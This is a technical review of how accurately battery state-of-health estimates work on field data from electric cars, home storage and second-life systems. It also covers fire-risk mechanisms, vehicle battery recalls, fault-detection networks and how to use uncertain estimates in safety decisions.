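Park and colleagues compared the SOH that cars report with their own measurement. Over 375 days up to February 2026, they collected data from 1,114 Hyundai, Kia, Genesis, Audi and Volkswagen vehicles in South Korea through each vehicle's diagnostic port. Of these, 730 reported an SOH. The other 384, including all 382 Audis and Volkswagens built on a shared platform, did not provide it through the port.

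The researchers had no capacity tests for the fleet, so they used slow charges at a nearly constant current instead. They counted the ampere-hours charged while the voltage per cell rose by about a tenth of a volt, typically from 3.60 to 3.72 volts. A cell with less capacity takes in less charge over the same rise. They kept only charges at 10 to 35 °C, cut the first and last three minutes of each, and required at least two charges per vehicle.

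The table compares the quarter of vehicles with the highest values and the quarter with the lowest. It also gives the rank correlation between measured capacity and displayed SOH, which is 1 if the vehicles rank in the same order on both measures and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Numbers of vehicles are in brackets.

| Vehicles | Gap in measured capacity | Gap in displayed SOH (points) | Correlation, strictly selected charges | Correlation, all vehicles with both values |
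|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kia EV6, Hyundai Ioniq 6, Genesis GV60 and GV70 | 16.4% (59) | 1.0 | 0.10 (39) | 0.02 (180) |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5, original long-range version | 12.2% (36) | 4.9 | 0.62 (19) | −0.18 (63) |
| Hyundai Porter and Kia Bongo commercial vehicles | 24.7% (52) | 0.4 | 0.24 (28) | 0.43 (81) |
| Kia Niro and Hyundai Kona | 20.7% (33) | 1.6 | 0.17 (23) | 0.25 (61) |

Park and colleagues conclude that displayed SOH is fundamentally unreliable. The display missed 93% of the vehicles in the lowest tenth by measured capacity. The 371 vehicles with a displayed SOH of at least 95% had measured capacities between 71 and 142% of a near-new reference, the 90th-percentile capacity for their platform.

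The highest correlation, 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.84), comes from only 19 cars, and it becomes negative when all 63 cars are included. For the commercial vehicles, however, the larger sample gives the higher correlation. The range from 0.10 to 0.62 therefore depends on how the researchers selected charges as well as on the vehicles.

The published capacity gaps between the top and bottom quarters of vehicles are probably too large. Repeated measurements of the same vehicle varied by 5 to 7%, and sorting vehicles by a noisy measurement creates a gap even if they are all equally healthy, because readings that are too low tend to fall in the bottom quarter and readings that are too high in the top. For normally distributed measurements, the averages of the two quarters differ by about 2.5 standard deviations. Park and colleagues report standard deviations of 6.2, 4.6, 8.8 and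 6.7% for the four rows, which would give gaps of about 16, 12, 22 and 17%. These are close to the published gaps, which suggests that the vehicles were sorted by measured capacity, although the paper at one point calls the groups usage quartiles. If each vehicle's value is the average of two charges, noise alone would produce a gap of 9 to 13%.

Some vehicles had longer charges, covering at least 0.25 V per cell, which should give a more precise measurement. Among these, the standard deviation of capacity was 1.4% for the Ioniq 5 (10 cars) and 3.6% for the commercial vehicles (24), compared with 7.1% for the EV6 group (27) and 9.6% for the Niro and Kona (23). The claim that commercial vehicles display 100% SOH after losing 25% of their capacity is therefore weak. The evidence that the displayed SOH is inaccurate is strongest for the EV6 group. Short and long charges ranked these cars in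 nearly the same order (correlation 0.91), and the displayed SOH had almost no relation to the capacity measured from the longer charges alone or from all charges.

Displayed SOH normally compares a car with itself when new, whereas Park and colleagues compare cars with one another. Two cars that left the factory with different batteries would differ in measured capacity even if neither had aged. This is probably why the Audi and Volkswagen measurements form two clusters about 27 points apart. The EV6 group also combines several models. A capacity of 142% is more likely to reflect a larger battery or a measurement error than exceptional health.

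Park and colleagues also tested their method on one laboratory cell of the type used in the Ioniq 5. The charge over part of the voltage range correlated with full capacity tests at above 0.80. But the cell aged from 100% to 9.7% SOH, and a good correlation over such a wide range does not prove that the method can distinguish a car at 90% from one at 95%. The fleet data are better evidence that the method detects real ageing, because on three of the platforms, vehicles that spent more time nearly fully charged had 2.1 to 4.6% less measured capacity.

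Manufacturers do not disclose how they calculate SOH, and their algorithms may not be learned models, so the results do not measure the accuracy of machine learning. Despite the paper's title, every displayed value in the four comparisons came from only Hyundai Motor Group. The owners had also chosen to subscribe to a battery-monitoring service. Three of the six researchers work for Betterwhy, which runs the service and could gain from demand for independent battery checks. They state that this did not influence the study. The code and summary data are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

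### A learned model tested against real capacity measurements

Hadzalic and colleagues, three of whom work for BMW, had much better reference values. Workshops measured each i3's capacity at the owner's request, using a slow discharge and charge at a constant temperature. The cars were up to ten years old and came from many climates. SOH is relative to the nominal capacity of 60 Ah.

The models use lifetime records such as age, mileage, average outdoor temperature, total charge delivered and the BMS's estimate of resistance growth, rather than charging curves, so they estimate how worn a car with a given history should be. Hadzalic and colleagues trained and tuned five conventional models on 450 labelled samples. They held out all data from 565 cars for testing, chosen so that every five-point band of SOH was represented. On these cars, the best model, gradient boosting (a sequence of small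 decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), had an RMSE of 3.1 points and an MAE of 2.3. The worst had an RMSE of 3.6. Errors were five points or more for 10 to 15% of the cars, depending on the model.

The researchers then asked what a manufacturer can do soon after launch, when few cars have had a capacity test. In their method, gradient boosting and a neural network each estimate the SOH of untested cars. If the two estimates agree to within one point, the estimate becomes a provisional label (pseudo-label) for further training. The researchers check the pseudo-labels against new capacity tests before accepting them. The table shows some results from a simulation of eight years of fleet ageing. The figures in brackets give the share of cars whose error reached five points.

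| Year | Cars with real labels | Test cars | SOH of test cars | RMSE with real labels only (points) | RMSE with pseudo-labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18 | 91–97% | 2.6 (0%) | 1.5 (0%) |
| 3 | 133 | 100 | 85–97% | 3.8 (14%) | 2.3 (3%) |
| 4 | 275 | 181 | 73–97% | 3.7 (18%) | 2.1 (7%) |
| 6 | 808 | 388 | 70–97% | 3.3 (13%) | 3.3 (11%) |
| 8 | 1,421 | 565 | 62–97% | 3.2 (10%) | 3.5 (13%) |

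Pseudo-labels helped most in the first four years. Later they made the results slightly worse, probably because wrong pseudo-labels accumulated. The average error of the pseudo-labels reached 2.9 points in the sixth year, and some were wrong by more than ten points. The error in the first year was low partly because the test cars all had an SOH between 91 and 97%.

The abstract reports that the method reduces "estimation error by 28%" when labels are scarce, but according to the results section, this is a reduction in the number of cars outside the five-point limit, not in the RMSE. The figure comes from a separate simulation in which the number of labelled cars grows from six to 600. In the worst case in that simulation, the model without pseudo-labels was wrong by almost 20 points.

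Some of the remaining errors are unsafe because they overstate battery health. One six-year-old car had a measured SOH of 70.3%, which the conventional model overestimated by 9.3 points and the new method by 5.5. Both estimates would have led to replacement with an 80% threshold, but with a 75% threshold the car would have stayed in service. Both models underestimated the SOH of another car, seven years old with under 27,000 kilometres, by 11.2 and 8.3 points. They were probably trained on too few cars that had aged mostly while parked.

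This field result comes closest to a fair comparison with laboratory work. The survey of laboratory studies cited earlier found RMSEs of 0.83 to 1.50% for whole cells left out of training, and the best i3 result of 3.1 points is two to four times as large. Both figures concern present capacity and units excluded from training. However, most laboratory models receive a detailed charging curve, so part of the gap may reflect missing information about the individual battery rather than the difficulty of field conditions. The i3 test also does not show how accurate the model would be on another make of car.

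### Labels taken from ordinary charging

Field studies without capacity tests often report much lower errors. Hadzalic and colleagues cite one that reported an RMSE of 0.13% on two vehicles and took its reference values from charges covering more than 40% of the battery's range. This error shows that a model can reproduce the output of a particular charge-counting procedure. It cannot establish how close the estimates are to the real capacity, since even consecutive laboratory tests can differ by up to 0.5%.

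Averaging capacity labels calculated from charging data makes them smoother but not necessarily more accurate. *Conditional Diffusion Modeling with Attention for Probabilistic Battery Capacity Prediction* (2025) calculated a capacity from each suitable charge of 20 vehicles and used the weekly mean as the true capacity, while acknowledging that an accurate state of charge is hard to obtain. If individual values have independent random errors of six points, the mean of ten has an error of about 1.9. But if the battery management system consistently misjudges the state of charge, averaging does not remove the resulting error, and testing against labels made in the same way will not reveal it.

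The 300 Chinese cars mentioned above come from a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* that released one of the largest public vehicle datasets. Masse counts 28,800 cells and 975 vehicle-years in it, or more than three years per car. Zhao and Træholt calculate a median SOH of 88.9% and find that SOH varies widely among cars with the same mileage, so mileage alone is a poor guide to health. This variation combines real differences between batteries with any errors in the SOH values, so it is not a model's error rate and cannot be fairly compared with a laboratory RMSE.

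The fleet is also unusual. Its cars typically covered 137 kilometres a day, or about 50,000 a year if driven daily, and 57% of charges ended at 95% full or higher. A model that performs well on these cars might do worse on private cars that are parked most of the time. The dataset contains relative times instead of calendar dates, so researchers cannot link a change in capacity to the season.

### Home storage and off-grid batteries

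Resting voltage is easier to estimate for home batteries than for cars, because home batteries often discharge slowly and steadily overnight, and at low current a battery's voltage stays close to its resting voltage. *Degradation mode estimation using reconstructed open circuit voltage curves* (Figgener, Bors and colleagues, 2024) used such periods in data from 21 German homes, recorded every second for up to eight years. It corrected the remaining difference using the battery's resistance, then combined many partial discharges into one voltage curve per year. Capacity tests in the homes supported the results.

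One of the systems lost 17% of its capacity between the first and seventh years. Over the same period, its BMS lowered the voltage at which discharging stops from about 3.4 to 3.3 volts per cell. This let the battery deliver slightly more charge, although it was no healthier. A model that uses deliverable charge as SOH would show the change as a recovery. Developers unaware of such a change may also blame the model for an apparent error that comes from the label.

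Figgener and colleagues reconstructed each system's curve from that system's own data, so their work does not provide an error for held-out systems that could be compared with the laboratory figures. They measured voltage for the whole battery, not for each cell, so a single weak cell could go unnoticed.

In the largest off-grid study, *Predicting battery end of life from solar off-grid system field data*, Aitio and Howey (2021) predicted whether a battery had reached the end of its life, rather than its state of health. They applied Gaussian processes to data from 1,027 batteries in solar home systems, each observed for 400 to 760 days. Their predictions were 73% accurate eight weeks before failure and 82% accurate at the point of failure. The batteries were lead-acid, so these figures do not apply directly to lithium-ion batteries.

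Aitio and Howey's labels came from the operator, who diagnosed capacity loss when a battery went in for repair. Masse notes that Aitio and Howey selected a roughly balanced set, with 491 batteries that had lost capacity and 536 that had not. Always guessing "not failed" would be right 52% of the time. In a fleet where failures are rarer, 73% accuracy would be much less useful. If 50 of 1,000 batteries were about to fail and the model classified 73% of each group correctly, it would detect 36 or 37 of the failures and raise about 256 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct. This kind of accuracy cannot be converted to an RMSE in SOH.

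### Each cell in a second-life system

Cornejo and colleagues estimated the health of 324 cells with unknown histories in a storage system built from used electric-car batteries. Each "cell" is a pair of cells connected in parallel, with a nominal capacity of 100 Ah, and twelve of these pairs in series form a module. The researchers used data from only 12.5 hours of operation, during which the system charged and discharged twice.

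The researchers represented each cell as a voltage source with resistances and a capacitor, and used Gaussian processes to learn how the voltage and one of the resistances depend on charge. They shifted and stretched all 324 voltage curves until the overlapping parts agreed, because most cells covered only part of their voltage range. The stretch gives each cell's capacity, and the shift gives its initial state of charge.

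The median SOH was 75.4%, but two cells were at 47.8% and 38.0%. An inspection traced both low values to faulty contacts on the metal bars that connect the cells, rather than to ordinary wear. The estimates also showed that some cells in each module were less charged than others, leaving 3.5 to 6.5 Ah unusable in most modules until the BMS balances the cells. Balancing can therefore increase a module's usable capacity without improving the health of any cell.

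A simpler model that received only each module's total voltage overestimated module SOH by 4 to 16% in 25 of the 27 modules, and by 24% and 31% in the two with faulty contacts. It predicted module voltage as accurately as the cell-by-cell models did, so a good voltage fit does not show that a model has identified the weakest cell. An operator who relies on such a model could expect far more energy than the module can deliver.

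About seven weeks after the first measurements, the researchers checked 96 cells in eight modules with a slow discharge and charge. The estimated capacities had an RMSE of 1.25 Ah, or about 1.25% of the nominal 100 Ah. After subtracting each module's average, the error was 0.55 Ah. The larger figure probably includes errors in the current sensor, which would shift the estimates for all twelve cells in a module in the same direction because they share the sensor.

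The RMSE of 1.25 points cannot be fairly compared with similar laboratory results on held-out cells, because the reference measurement used the same onboard sensors as the estimate, and an error common to both would not show. Both calculations also use the same reference points to extrapolate capacity beyond the measured voltages. Neither faulty cell was among the 96 checked, because one was in a part of the system that the check did not cover and the researchers had repaired the other beforehand. The accuracy for the most degraded cells is therefore unknown. Cornejo and colleagues write that verifying the absolute capacities would require testing the cells individually in a laboratory.

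## What state of health does and does not say about fire risk

A battery can endanger its users by running out of energy or power, as when a drone can no longer hold its height, or by overheating and catching fire. SOH is directly relevant to the first danger but only indirectly relevant to the second. Some ageing processes make a cell easier to ignite as they reduce its capacity, others hardly change its stability, and a defect that starts a fire may have almost no effect on capacity beforehand.

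### How a cell overheats

Every working cell produces heat, and its temperature stays steady as long as the heat can escape. *A Review of Failure Modes and Safety Strategies of Lithium-Ion Batteries* explains that when heat cannot escape, the core warms until the electrolyte and the metal oxides in the positive electrode begin to decompose. Decomposition releases more heat, which speeds up the decomposition. This loop, called thermal runaway, can end in a fire that spreads to neighbouring cells.

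The most direct trigger is an internal short circuit, a path between the electrodes that turns stored energy into heat inside the cell. A manufacturing defect, a needle of plated lithium, or a crash that crushes the cell can create such a path. Overcharging is one cause of plating, and it also leaves more energy in the cell. Outside heat, such as from a burning cell nearby, can start the decomposition without a short circuit.

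A short circuit can be present long before it affects SOH. Suppose a 60 Ah cell at 4 volts has a defect that connects its electrodes through a resistance of 100 ohms. The defect leaks 40 milliamperes and produces 0.16 watts, which hardly warms the cell. During a three-hour capacity test it drains 0.12 Ah, or 0.2% of the capacity, less than the 0.5% by which consecutive laboratory tests can differ. If the resistance later drops to 0.1 ohms, the heat rises to about 160 watts, concentrated in one spot. The cell's SOH could have been 95% until then. Its resting voltage would have been a better indicator of the short, because the original leak drains 1.6% of the charge per day, faster than the neighbouring cells lose charge.

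A cell at 70% SOH that has slowly lost lithium to the surface film on its negative electrode may have no short circuit and no plated metal. It also stores less energy when full than when new. Such a cell may be useless in a drone but still about as stable as a new one if the operator reduces the load. The load matters because doubling a cell's resistance doubles the resistive heat at the same current. The review cites simulations by Tulabi and Bubbico in which aged cells heated up faster even at normal currents. The difference between core and surface temperature also grew, so a surface sensor would underestimate the temperature inside.

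### Tests on aged cells

Laboratories measure thermal stability with an accelerating rate calorimeter, an insulated chamber that warms a cell in small steps and checks after each one whether the cell continues to warm by itself. Once it does, the chamber matches the cell's temperature so that almost no heat escapes. The onset temperature is the point at which self-heating first exceeds a set rate, often 0.02 °C per minute. If self-heating starts at that rate and doubles with every 10 °C rise, the cell takes six hours to warm by the first 10 °C, three hours to warm by the next 10 °C, and about 12 hours in total to reach runaway.

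The temperature at which a cell starts to heat itself can depend more on the way it aged than on how much it aged. *Thermal Safety Frontiers in Electrochemical Energy Storage*, a review, cites a comparison of ageing routes in which cycling at low temperature was the most hazardous. The cold-cycled cells began to heat themselves at about 20 °C below the onset temperature of fresh cells, and they reached runaway sooner. If the rate of self-heating doubles every 10 °C, a cell with a 20 °C lower onset heats itself four times as fast as a fresh one at any given temperature. The review attributes the difference to plated lithium, which reacts with the electrolyte at relatively low temperatures and can also cause short circuits. Long cycling at room temperature mainly thickened the surface film and had only a minor effect. Warm storage also consumes lithium mainly through film growth, so a cell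 that faded in a hot warehouse should behave more like the cells cycled at room temperature than a cell that was fast-charged in winter would.

*Failure Mechanism and Thermal Runaway in Batteries during Micro-Overcharge Aging* provides a more direct test, because it compares cells at the same SOH. The researchers aged cells at different temperatures by repeatedly overcharging them slightly until each had fallen to 80%. The cell aged at 0 °C had the lowest onset temperature but took the longest to reach runaway. The cell aged at −20 °C reached runaway soonest, and the one aged at 25 °C reached the highest peak temperature. The researchers attribute the 0 °C cell's low onset temperature to the cold, which promoted plating, and to the number of overcharges, since it needed more than any other cell to reach 80%. A correct SOH reading of 80% would not have distinguished between these cells on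 any of the three measures.

Plating also makes new cells less stable. *Lithium-Ion Battery Safety Evaluation by Quantifying Lithium Plating Degree* reports tests on five fresh cells whose negative electrodes had only 0.65 times the capacity of their positive ones. The researchers charged one cell to a reference level and the others to between 110 and 140% of it. Self-heating was first detected at 150.6 °C in the reference cell, and at lower temperatures the more the others had been overcharged. None of the cells had aged, so their SOH did not reflect this difference. The researchers caution that slower reactions begin below the detected onset, which depends on the 0.02 °C detection threshold. Onset temperatures from different laboratories are therefore comparable only if the thresholds match.

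Ageing improves stability in some cells. *A multiscale X-ray CT study of degradation and safety behaviour* compared positive electrodes made of single crystals with polycrystalline ones, whose particles are clusters of small crystals. Cycling lowered the temperatures at which self-heating and runaway began in the polycrystalline cells but raised both in the single-crystal cells, even though the single-crystal cells had gone through more cycles. The polycrystalline particles had cracked, which exposes more surface to the electrolyte, while the single crystals had stayed whole. The researchers say the exact reason for the improvement is unclear, but they suggest that the aged cells held less energy, that some components had degraded into less reactive substances and that the surface film had become more stable. However, they also cite earlier work in which a thicker film contained more metallic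 lithium and lowered the onset temperature.

These experiments cover few cells and do not provide a formula for converting SOH into an onset temperature. They do suggest that the most useful records for an operator are those of cold charging and overcharging, which indicate plating better than capacity does, and of the positive-electrode material, which can determine whether stability rises or falls with age.

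### A weak cell inside a healthy average

Fires usually start in one cell, but an operator often sees a single SOH figure for the whole pack. Cells connected in parallel are especially hard to check because they share one voltage, and the BMS normally does not measure the current through each. *Estimation of Cell-to-Cell Variation and State of Health for Battery Modules* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) defines the SOH of a module of parallel cells as the mean of its cells' SOH. By this definition, a module with cells at 95, 95 and 70% has the same SOH (86.7%) as one with cells at 87, 87 and 86%. In a pack with 96 of these three-cell modules in series, a 25-point drop in one cell lowers the pack average by less than 0.1 point.

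Unequal cells share current unevenly, so they also heat and age unevenly. Researchers disagree about whether the differences grow or shrink. In some studies the healthier cells carried more of the load and aged faster, which narrowed the gap. This narrowing can be slow. Zhou and Sun cite cells that all started at 100% and still differed by 5% when the module had fallen to 65%.

Zhou and Sun estimate both the mean SOH of a module's cells and the spread between them from the module's charging curve. They measure spread as the standard deviation of the cells' SOH, which is 11.8 points for the first trio above and 0.5 for the second. They tested the method on modules of three nickel-cobalt-aluminium cells at several charging rates. An operator could infer from a large spread that a module is uneven, but not which cell is responsible. Nor would the operator detect the leaking cell in the earlier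 example this way, because its capacity was normal.

### What diagnostic software missed in two recalls

Two recalls of electric cars show how difficult it is to find a few dangerous batteries among thousands. In both, the manufacturer installed software to detect faults that could cause fires. The fires that followed are evidence of how well this software detected fire risk, but they do not measure the accuracy of SOH models, because the software did not forecast SOH.

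Several of General Motors' Chevrolet Bolts caught fire while parked. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-701* (2021), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the company describes 12 suspected battery fires, five of which it had confirmed as apparently battery-related. It had charge records for four of those five cars, and all four batteries had been at a high state of charge. The company blamed rare manufacturing defects in the cells and estimated that 1% of 50,932 cars were affected. It first limited charging to 90%. From late April 2021, dealers tested the battery modules, replaced any that failed and installed software meant to detect changes in module performance "before problems can develop".

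That July, General Motors learned of alleged battery fires in two cars that had already received the full remedy. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-560* (2021), an examination of one car found that the battery was the likely source. Nobody could inspect the other, and the cause of that fire remained unknown. The remedy therefore probably failed in the first car and may have failed in the second. General Motors did not report whether the first car's modules had all passed the dealer's test or the dealer had replaced some.

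Engineers from General Motors and its supplier LG then traced the fires to two rare defects in the same cell. NHTSA's *Electric Vehicle Battery Fires* (2022), which closed the regulator's investigation, reports that together they caused an internal short circuit. Charging to full after a deep discharge appeared to make the condition worse. Both defects arose during manufacture, so an affected cell had them at 100% SOH. NHTSA counted 24 reported fires among an estimated 86,172 cars, or about one in 3,600. If 1% of the cars had the defects, only about one defective car in 36 had burned by then.

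General Motors decided to replace the defective modules in the 2017 to 2019 cars. After a fire in a car outside that group, it extended the recall to 52,417 newer cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-650* (2023). It replaced the whole pack in cars it had determined might contain defective modules, and in the rest it again relied on diagnostic software to find any that needed replacing.

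Similarly, Jaguar Land Rover recalled 6,422 I-Pace cars in the United States in June 2023 after several fires. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-369* (2023) describes new software that monitors the battery for conditions that may lead to overheating. If it finds them, it warns the driver and limits charging to 75%, and a dealer then inspects the battery. Jaguar Land Rover's *Battery Energy Control Module (BECM) software update* (2023), a dealer bulletin, mentions the battery's "electrical health" but describes a fault warning, not an estimate of remaining capacity. The software could take up to 30 days to produce a warning, so owners had to keep parking away from buildings for a month after the update.

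The software did find faults. Jaguar Land Rover's *H484*, a chronology of a later recall, reports that packs built from March to May 2018 were triggering its error states. The supplier asked for permission to replace the complete pack in every such car with a flagged module. But the software also missed dangerous batteries:

| Model year | US cars in the later recall | Evidence after the software update | Manufacturer's response |
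|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,760 | Three fires in the US in 2024 | 80% charge limit, then buy-back of the cars |
| 2020 and 2021 | 2,278 | No US fires reported; further reports from other countries | 90% charge limit until a permanent remedy is ready |

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V633* (2025), the company concluded that the software did not provide "an appropriate level of protection" for the 2019 cars. The report also identifies a danger specific to such tools: owners with the update believed their cars were protected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V067* (2026) covers the newer cars. By then, inspections had linked short circuits to a folded tab on the negative electrode, but other conditions that the supplier had not identified probably had to be present too. The company saw no sign of elevated risk in cars from 2022 onwards, whose cells came from an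 improved production line.

Some problems after a recall come from installation. Jaguar Land Rover's *H471* (2024) describes an I-Pace that overheated although its recall was marked as complete. The dealer had used an unapproved tool that did not contain the new software, so the car was not running the software meant to detect the fault. General Motors had a less dangerous problem of this kind in 2024, when an incorrect update left a customer's car limited to 80% charge (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-812*).

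The filings do not include the number of defective batteries the software found or missed, so they do not provide a detection rate. According to the filings, when detection could not be trusted, both companies limited the charge, which reduces the energy available to a fire, and replaced batteries or bought back cars based on when the batteries were made.

### Fault detectors that learn from vehicle data

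Researchers have trained neural networks to find faulty batteries from data that vehicles already record. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic fault detection of li-ion battery via dynamical deep learning*, used over 690,000 charging records from 347 electric cars, 55 of which had battery faults that drivers had reported and engineers had confirmed. The faults included lithium plating, overheating, abnormal voltages and short range, so not all of them were fire hazards. Because the researchers removed the data at or near each failure, a successful detector has to recognise the problem at least days ahead.

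Their network takes the current and state of charge during charging and estimates the voltage and temperature that should result. A large difference between the estimated and measured values suggests a fault. The network checks whether the battery responds normally to whatever current it receives, whereas an ordinary anomaly detector may flag a healthy battery because its owner charges it in an unusual way. Each car's score is the average of its largest errors.

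The network's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 88.6%, compared with 72.8% for the best of five other methods. This figure is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty car scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, and guessing would give 50%. To choose the alarm threshold, Zhang and colleagues minimised the expected cost per car:

cost = p × (1 − D) × F + [p × D + (1 − p) × A] × I

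The cost of a detection method depends on the share of faulty cars it detects and the share of healthy cars that raise a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 0.038 to 0.075% of cars have a fault, that an undetected fault costs 1 to 5 million yuan, and that an inspection costs 8,000 to 55,000 yuan. At the midpoints of these ranges, a fleet that inspects no cars loses 1,695 yuan per car per year. The network reduced this to 850 yuan, while a conventional method based on variation in the readings reduced it only to 1,690 yuan.

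Cost was lowest at a setting that detected about half of the faulty cars. A more sensitive setting would raise too many false alarms, because at these prices a rise of one percentage point in the false alarm rate costs as much as a rise of 19 points in the detection rate saves.

Zhang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this setting, but the cost formula implies that it was well below 1%, because missed faults alone account for nearly all of the 850 yuan. The test was too small to confirm such a low rate, since even if none of the 292 healthy cars had triggered an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. The researchers also could not determine how early the network warns of a failure, because it found anomalies throughout the faulty cars' records.

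Li, Che and colleagues (2026) report higher detection rates in *Cross-modal topology decodes battery faults from sparse voltage snapshots*. Their network compares each cell's voltage with the pack median during 500 seconds around the end of a charge. It distinguishes healthy cells from four kinds of fault: excessive differences between cells, abnormal self-discharge, abnormal capacity loss and internal short circuits. Only abnormal capacity loss corresponds directly to SOH. Across snapshot lengths, the network detected more than 95% of faults with false-positive rates of up to 3%, and it recognised over 96.2% of the samples with internal short circuits. In one car, it detected a fault when the cell's voltage differed from the median by only 3 millivolts.

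This result may overstate performance on the road. The 47,968 samples come from only 99 cars, so if the five-fold validation split samples rather than cars, data from the same car could appear in both the training and test sets and inflate the result. Engineers labelled the faults after recalling cars that already had fault logs, and some of the short circuits were at a late stage. A hidden defect like the Bolt's may produce no log until the fire. The false-positive rate also applies to each snapshot. At a rate of 1%, a car that charges 300 times a year would average three false alarms a year, even if the software checked only one cell per charge.

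Other recent datasets are larger or more realistic in some respects. *Model-constrained deep learning for online fault diagnosis in Li-ion batteries* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used data from 515 vehicles to diagnose electrolyte leaks, short circuits, thermal runaway and abnormal ageing. *SynForceNet* (Chen, Su and Zheng, 2026) used 8.6 million records from only 20 vehicles, and 3,204 of those records (0.037%) were anomalous. Its network was trained only on normal records, so it did not need many examples of faults. Compared with four other detectors, the network improved the detection rate by an average of 7.59% and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) by 27.92%.

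### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Chen and colleagues measured precision on test sets that were half anomalous, which hides how much precision falls when faults are rare, as in the off-grid battery study. On such a test set, a detector that finds 95% of faults and raises false alarms on 3% of normal records has a precision of 97%. If only 0.037% of records are anomalous, as in their full dataset, its precision is 1.2%. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because a detector that never raises an alarm would be right about 99.96% of these records. Li and colleagues call this the accuracy paradox and therefore also report the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate. Their F1 score was 0.84 and their accuracy was 0.96.

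The table applies several detection and false-alarm rates to a fleet of 100,000 cars, 50 of them faulty, a proportion within the range that Zhang and colleagues estimate for Chinese cities. It counts one decision per car.

| Faulty cars detected | False-alarm rate | Faults found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| 50% | 1% | 25 | 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 48 | 100 | 32% |
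| 95% | 1% | 48 | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 95% | 3% | 48 | 3,000 | 1.6% |

Precision depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Raising detection from 50% to 95% less than doubles precision, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by seven or eight. To show that a detector is usable in a large fleet, developers therefore need data from thousands of healthy cars as well as more examples of faults.

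A detector with low precision can still be worth using. Under the middle cost estimates of Zhang and colleagues, an undetected fault costs about 95 times as much as an inspection, so even the detector in the last row, with one correct alarm in 64, would save money. This calculation assumes that an inspection always finds the fault, but in the Bolt recall, the battery probably caused a fire in at least one car after a dealer had completed the diagnostic procedure.

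## Using an uncertain estimate in a safety decision

An operator has to turn an SOH estimate into a decision, such as whether a drone may fly or whether a pack has to be replaced. The simplest rule is to compare the estimate with a threshold. If a drone's route requires an SOH of at least 75% and the estimate is 78%, the drone flies. This rule does not account for how wrong the estimate may be. It also treats overestimates and underestimates the same, although an overestimate can end in a crash and an underestimate can cancel a flight that would have been safe.

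### Lower bounds and unequal costs

A one-sided lower bound is a value that the true SOH should exceed with a stated probability. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution,

lower bound = estimate − bias − z × standard deviation of the errors,

where z is 1.64 for a probability of 95%, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%. The drone then flies only if the bound is at least 75%. Bogaert and de Pater recommend planning operations this way so that an overestimate does not bring down a drone. They expect operators to use bounds with a high stated probability, and at the 99% level their own model was overconfident.

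The lower limit of a two-sided 90% interval is a 95% lower bound only if the true state of health falls above and below the interval equally often. Developers who do not want to assume a normal distribution can use conformal prediction to set the bound from past overestimates, but a 99.9% bound then requires at least 999 independent calibration cases.

The costs of the two mistakes determine which probability to use. Let p be the chance that the true SOH is below 75%, F the cost of running short in the air and G the cost of cancelling the flight. Flying has an expected cost of p × F, so it is the cheaper choice when

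p < G / F.

If a cancelled flight costs 50 euros and a lost drone 50,000, the operator should accept a risk of at most 0.1%, which corresponds to the 99.9% bound. If the two costs were 50 and 500 euros, a 90% bound would be enough. Where a crash could injure someone, an operator or regulator would normally set the tolerable risk directly instead of putting a price on the injury.

### A drone with three points to spare

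The estimate is 78% and the requirement is 75%, so the drone falls short if the estimate is more than three points too high. Filgueira da Silva and colleagues reported an RMSE of 0.781 points with domain alignment and 1.637 points without it, on simulated cells in changed conditions. The table gives the chance of falling short for each RMSE under different assumptions about the errors.

| Errors | RMSE of 0.781 | RMSE of 1.637 |
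|---|---|---|
| Normal, no bias | 0.006% | 3.3% |
| Same scatter, plus a constant overestimate of two points | 10% | 27% |
| Heavier tails, no bias, same RMSE | 0.35% | 2.5% |

In the first row, the three-point margin is 3.8 standard deviations for the more accurate network and 1.8 for the other. The less accurate network has roughly twice the RMSE, but its risk is more than 500 times as high, at about one in 30 compared with one in 16,000. The 99.9% lower bounds are 75.6% and 72.9%, so an operator who accepts a risk of 0.1% would fly based on the more accurate network's estimate but not the other's.

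A bias of two points uses up two-thirds of the margin, and the operator should then ground the drone whichever network made the forecast. If the test batteries had the same bias, the operator could detect it because the RMSE would rise to 2.1 or 2.6 points. But a bias that appears only in service, for example after a switch to longer flights, leaves the published RMSE unchanged.

The third row uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same RMSE. Most of its errors are smaller than those of the normal distribution, but a few are much larger. For the more accurate network, the risk is 56 times as high as in the first row and exceeds the 0.1% limit, so the operator should ground the drone even though the RMSE is the same. For the less accurate network, the risk falls slightly, because a three-point error is not extreme relative to its RMSE. The shape of the tail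 therefore matters most when the margin is large compared with the RMSE, as it should be in a safety decision.

All these figures assume that errors are equally large at every SOH. In Lim and See's tests, the average error on the oldest cells was two to three times the overall average, so an operator should use the error measured on cells near the threshold.

A route also needs a limit on battery resistance, because the load at take-off and landing lowers the voltage. In the electric-aircraft data that Liu and colleagues used, the voltage drops quickly to 3.68 volts at take-off.

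### How many batteries it takes to show a low failure rate

Suppose developers test a model on n independent cells and never find a dangerous overestimate. If the true share of cells with such errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n.

The approximation works well above about 30 cells, and the first row of the table uses the exact formula.

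| Cells tested without a dangerous overestimate | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 124 | 2.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

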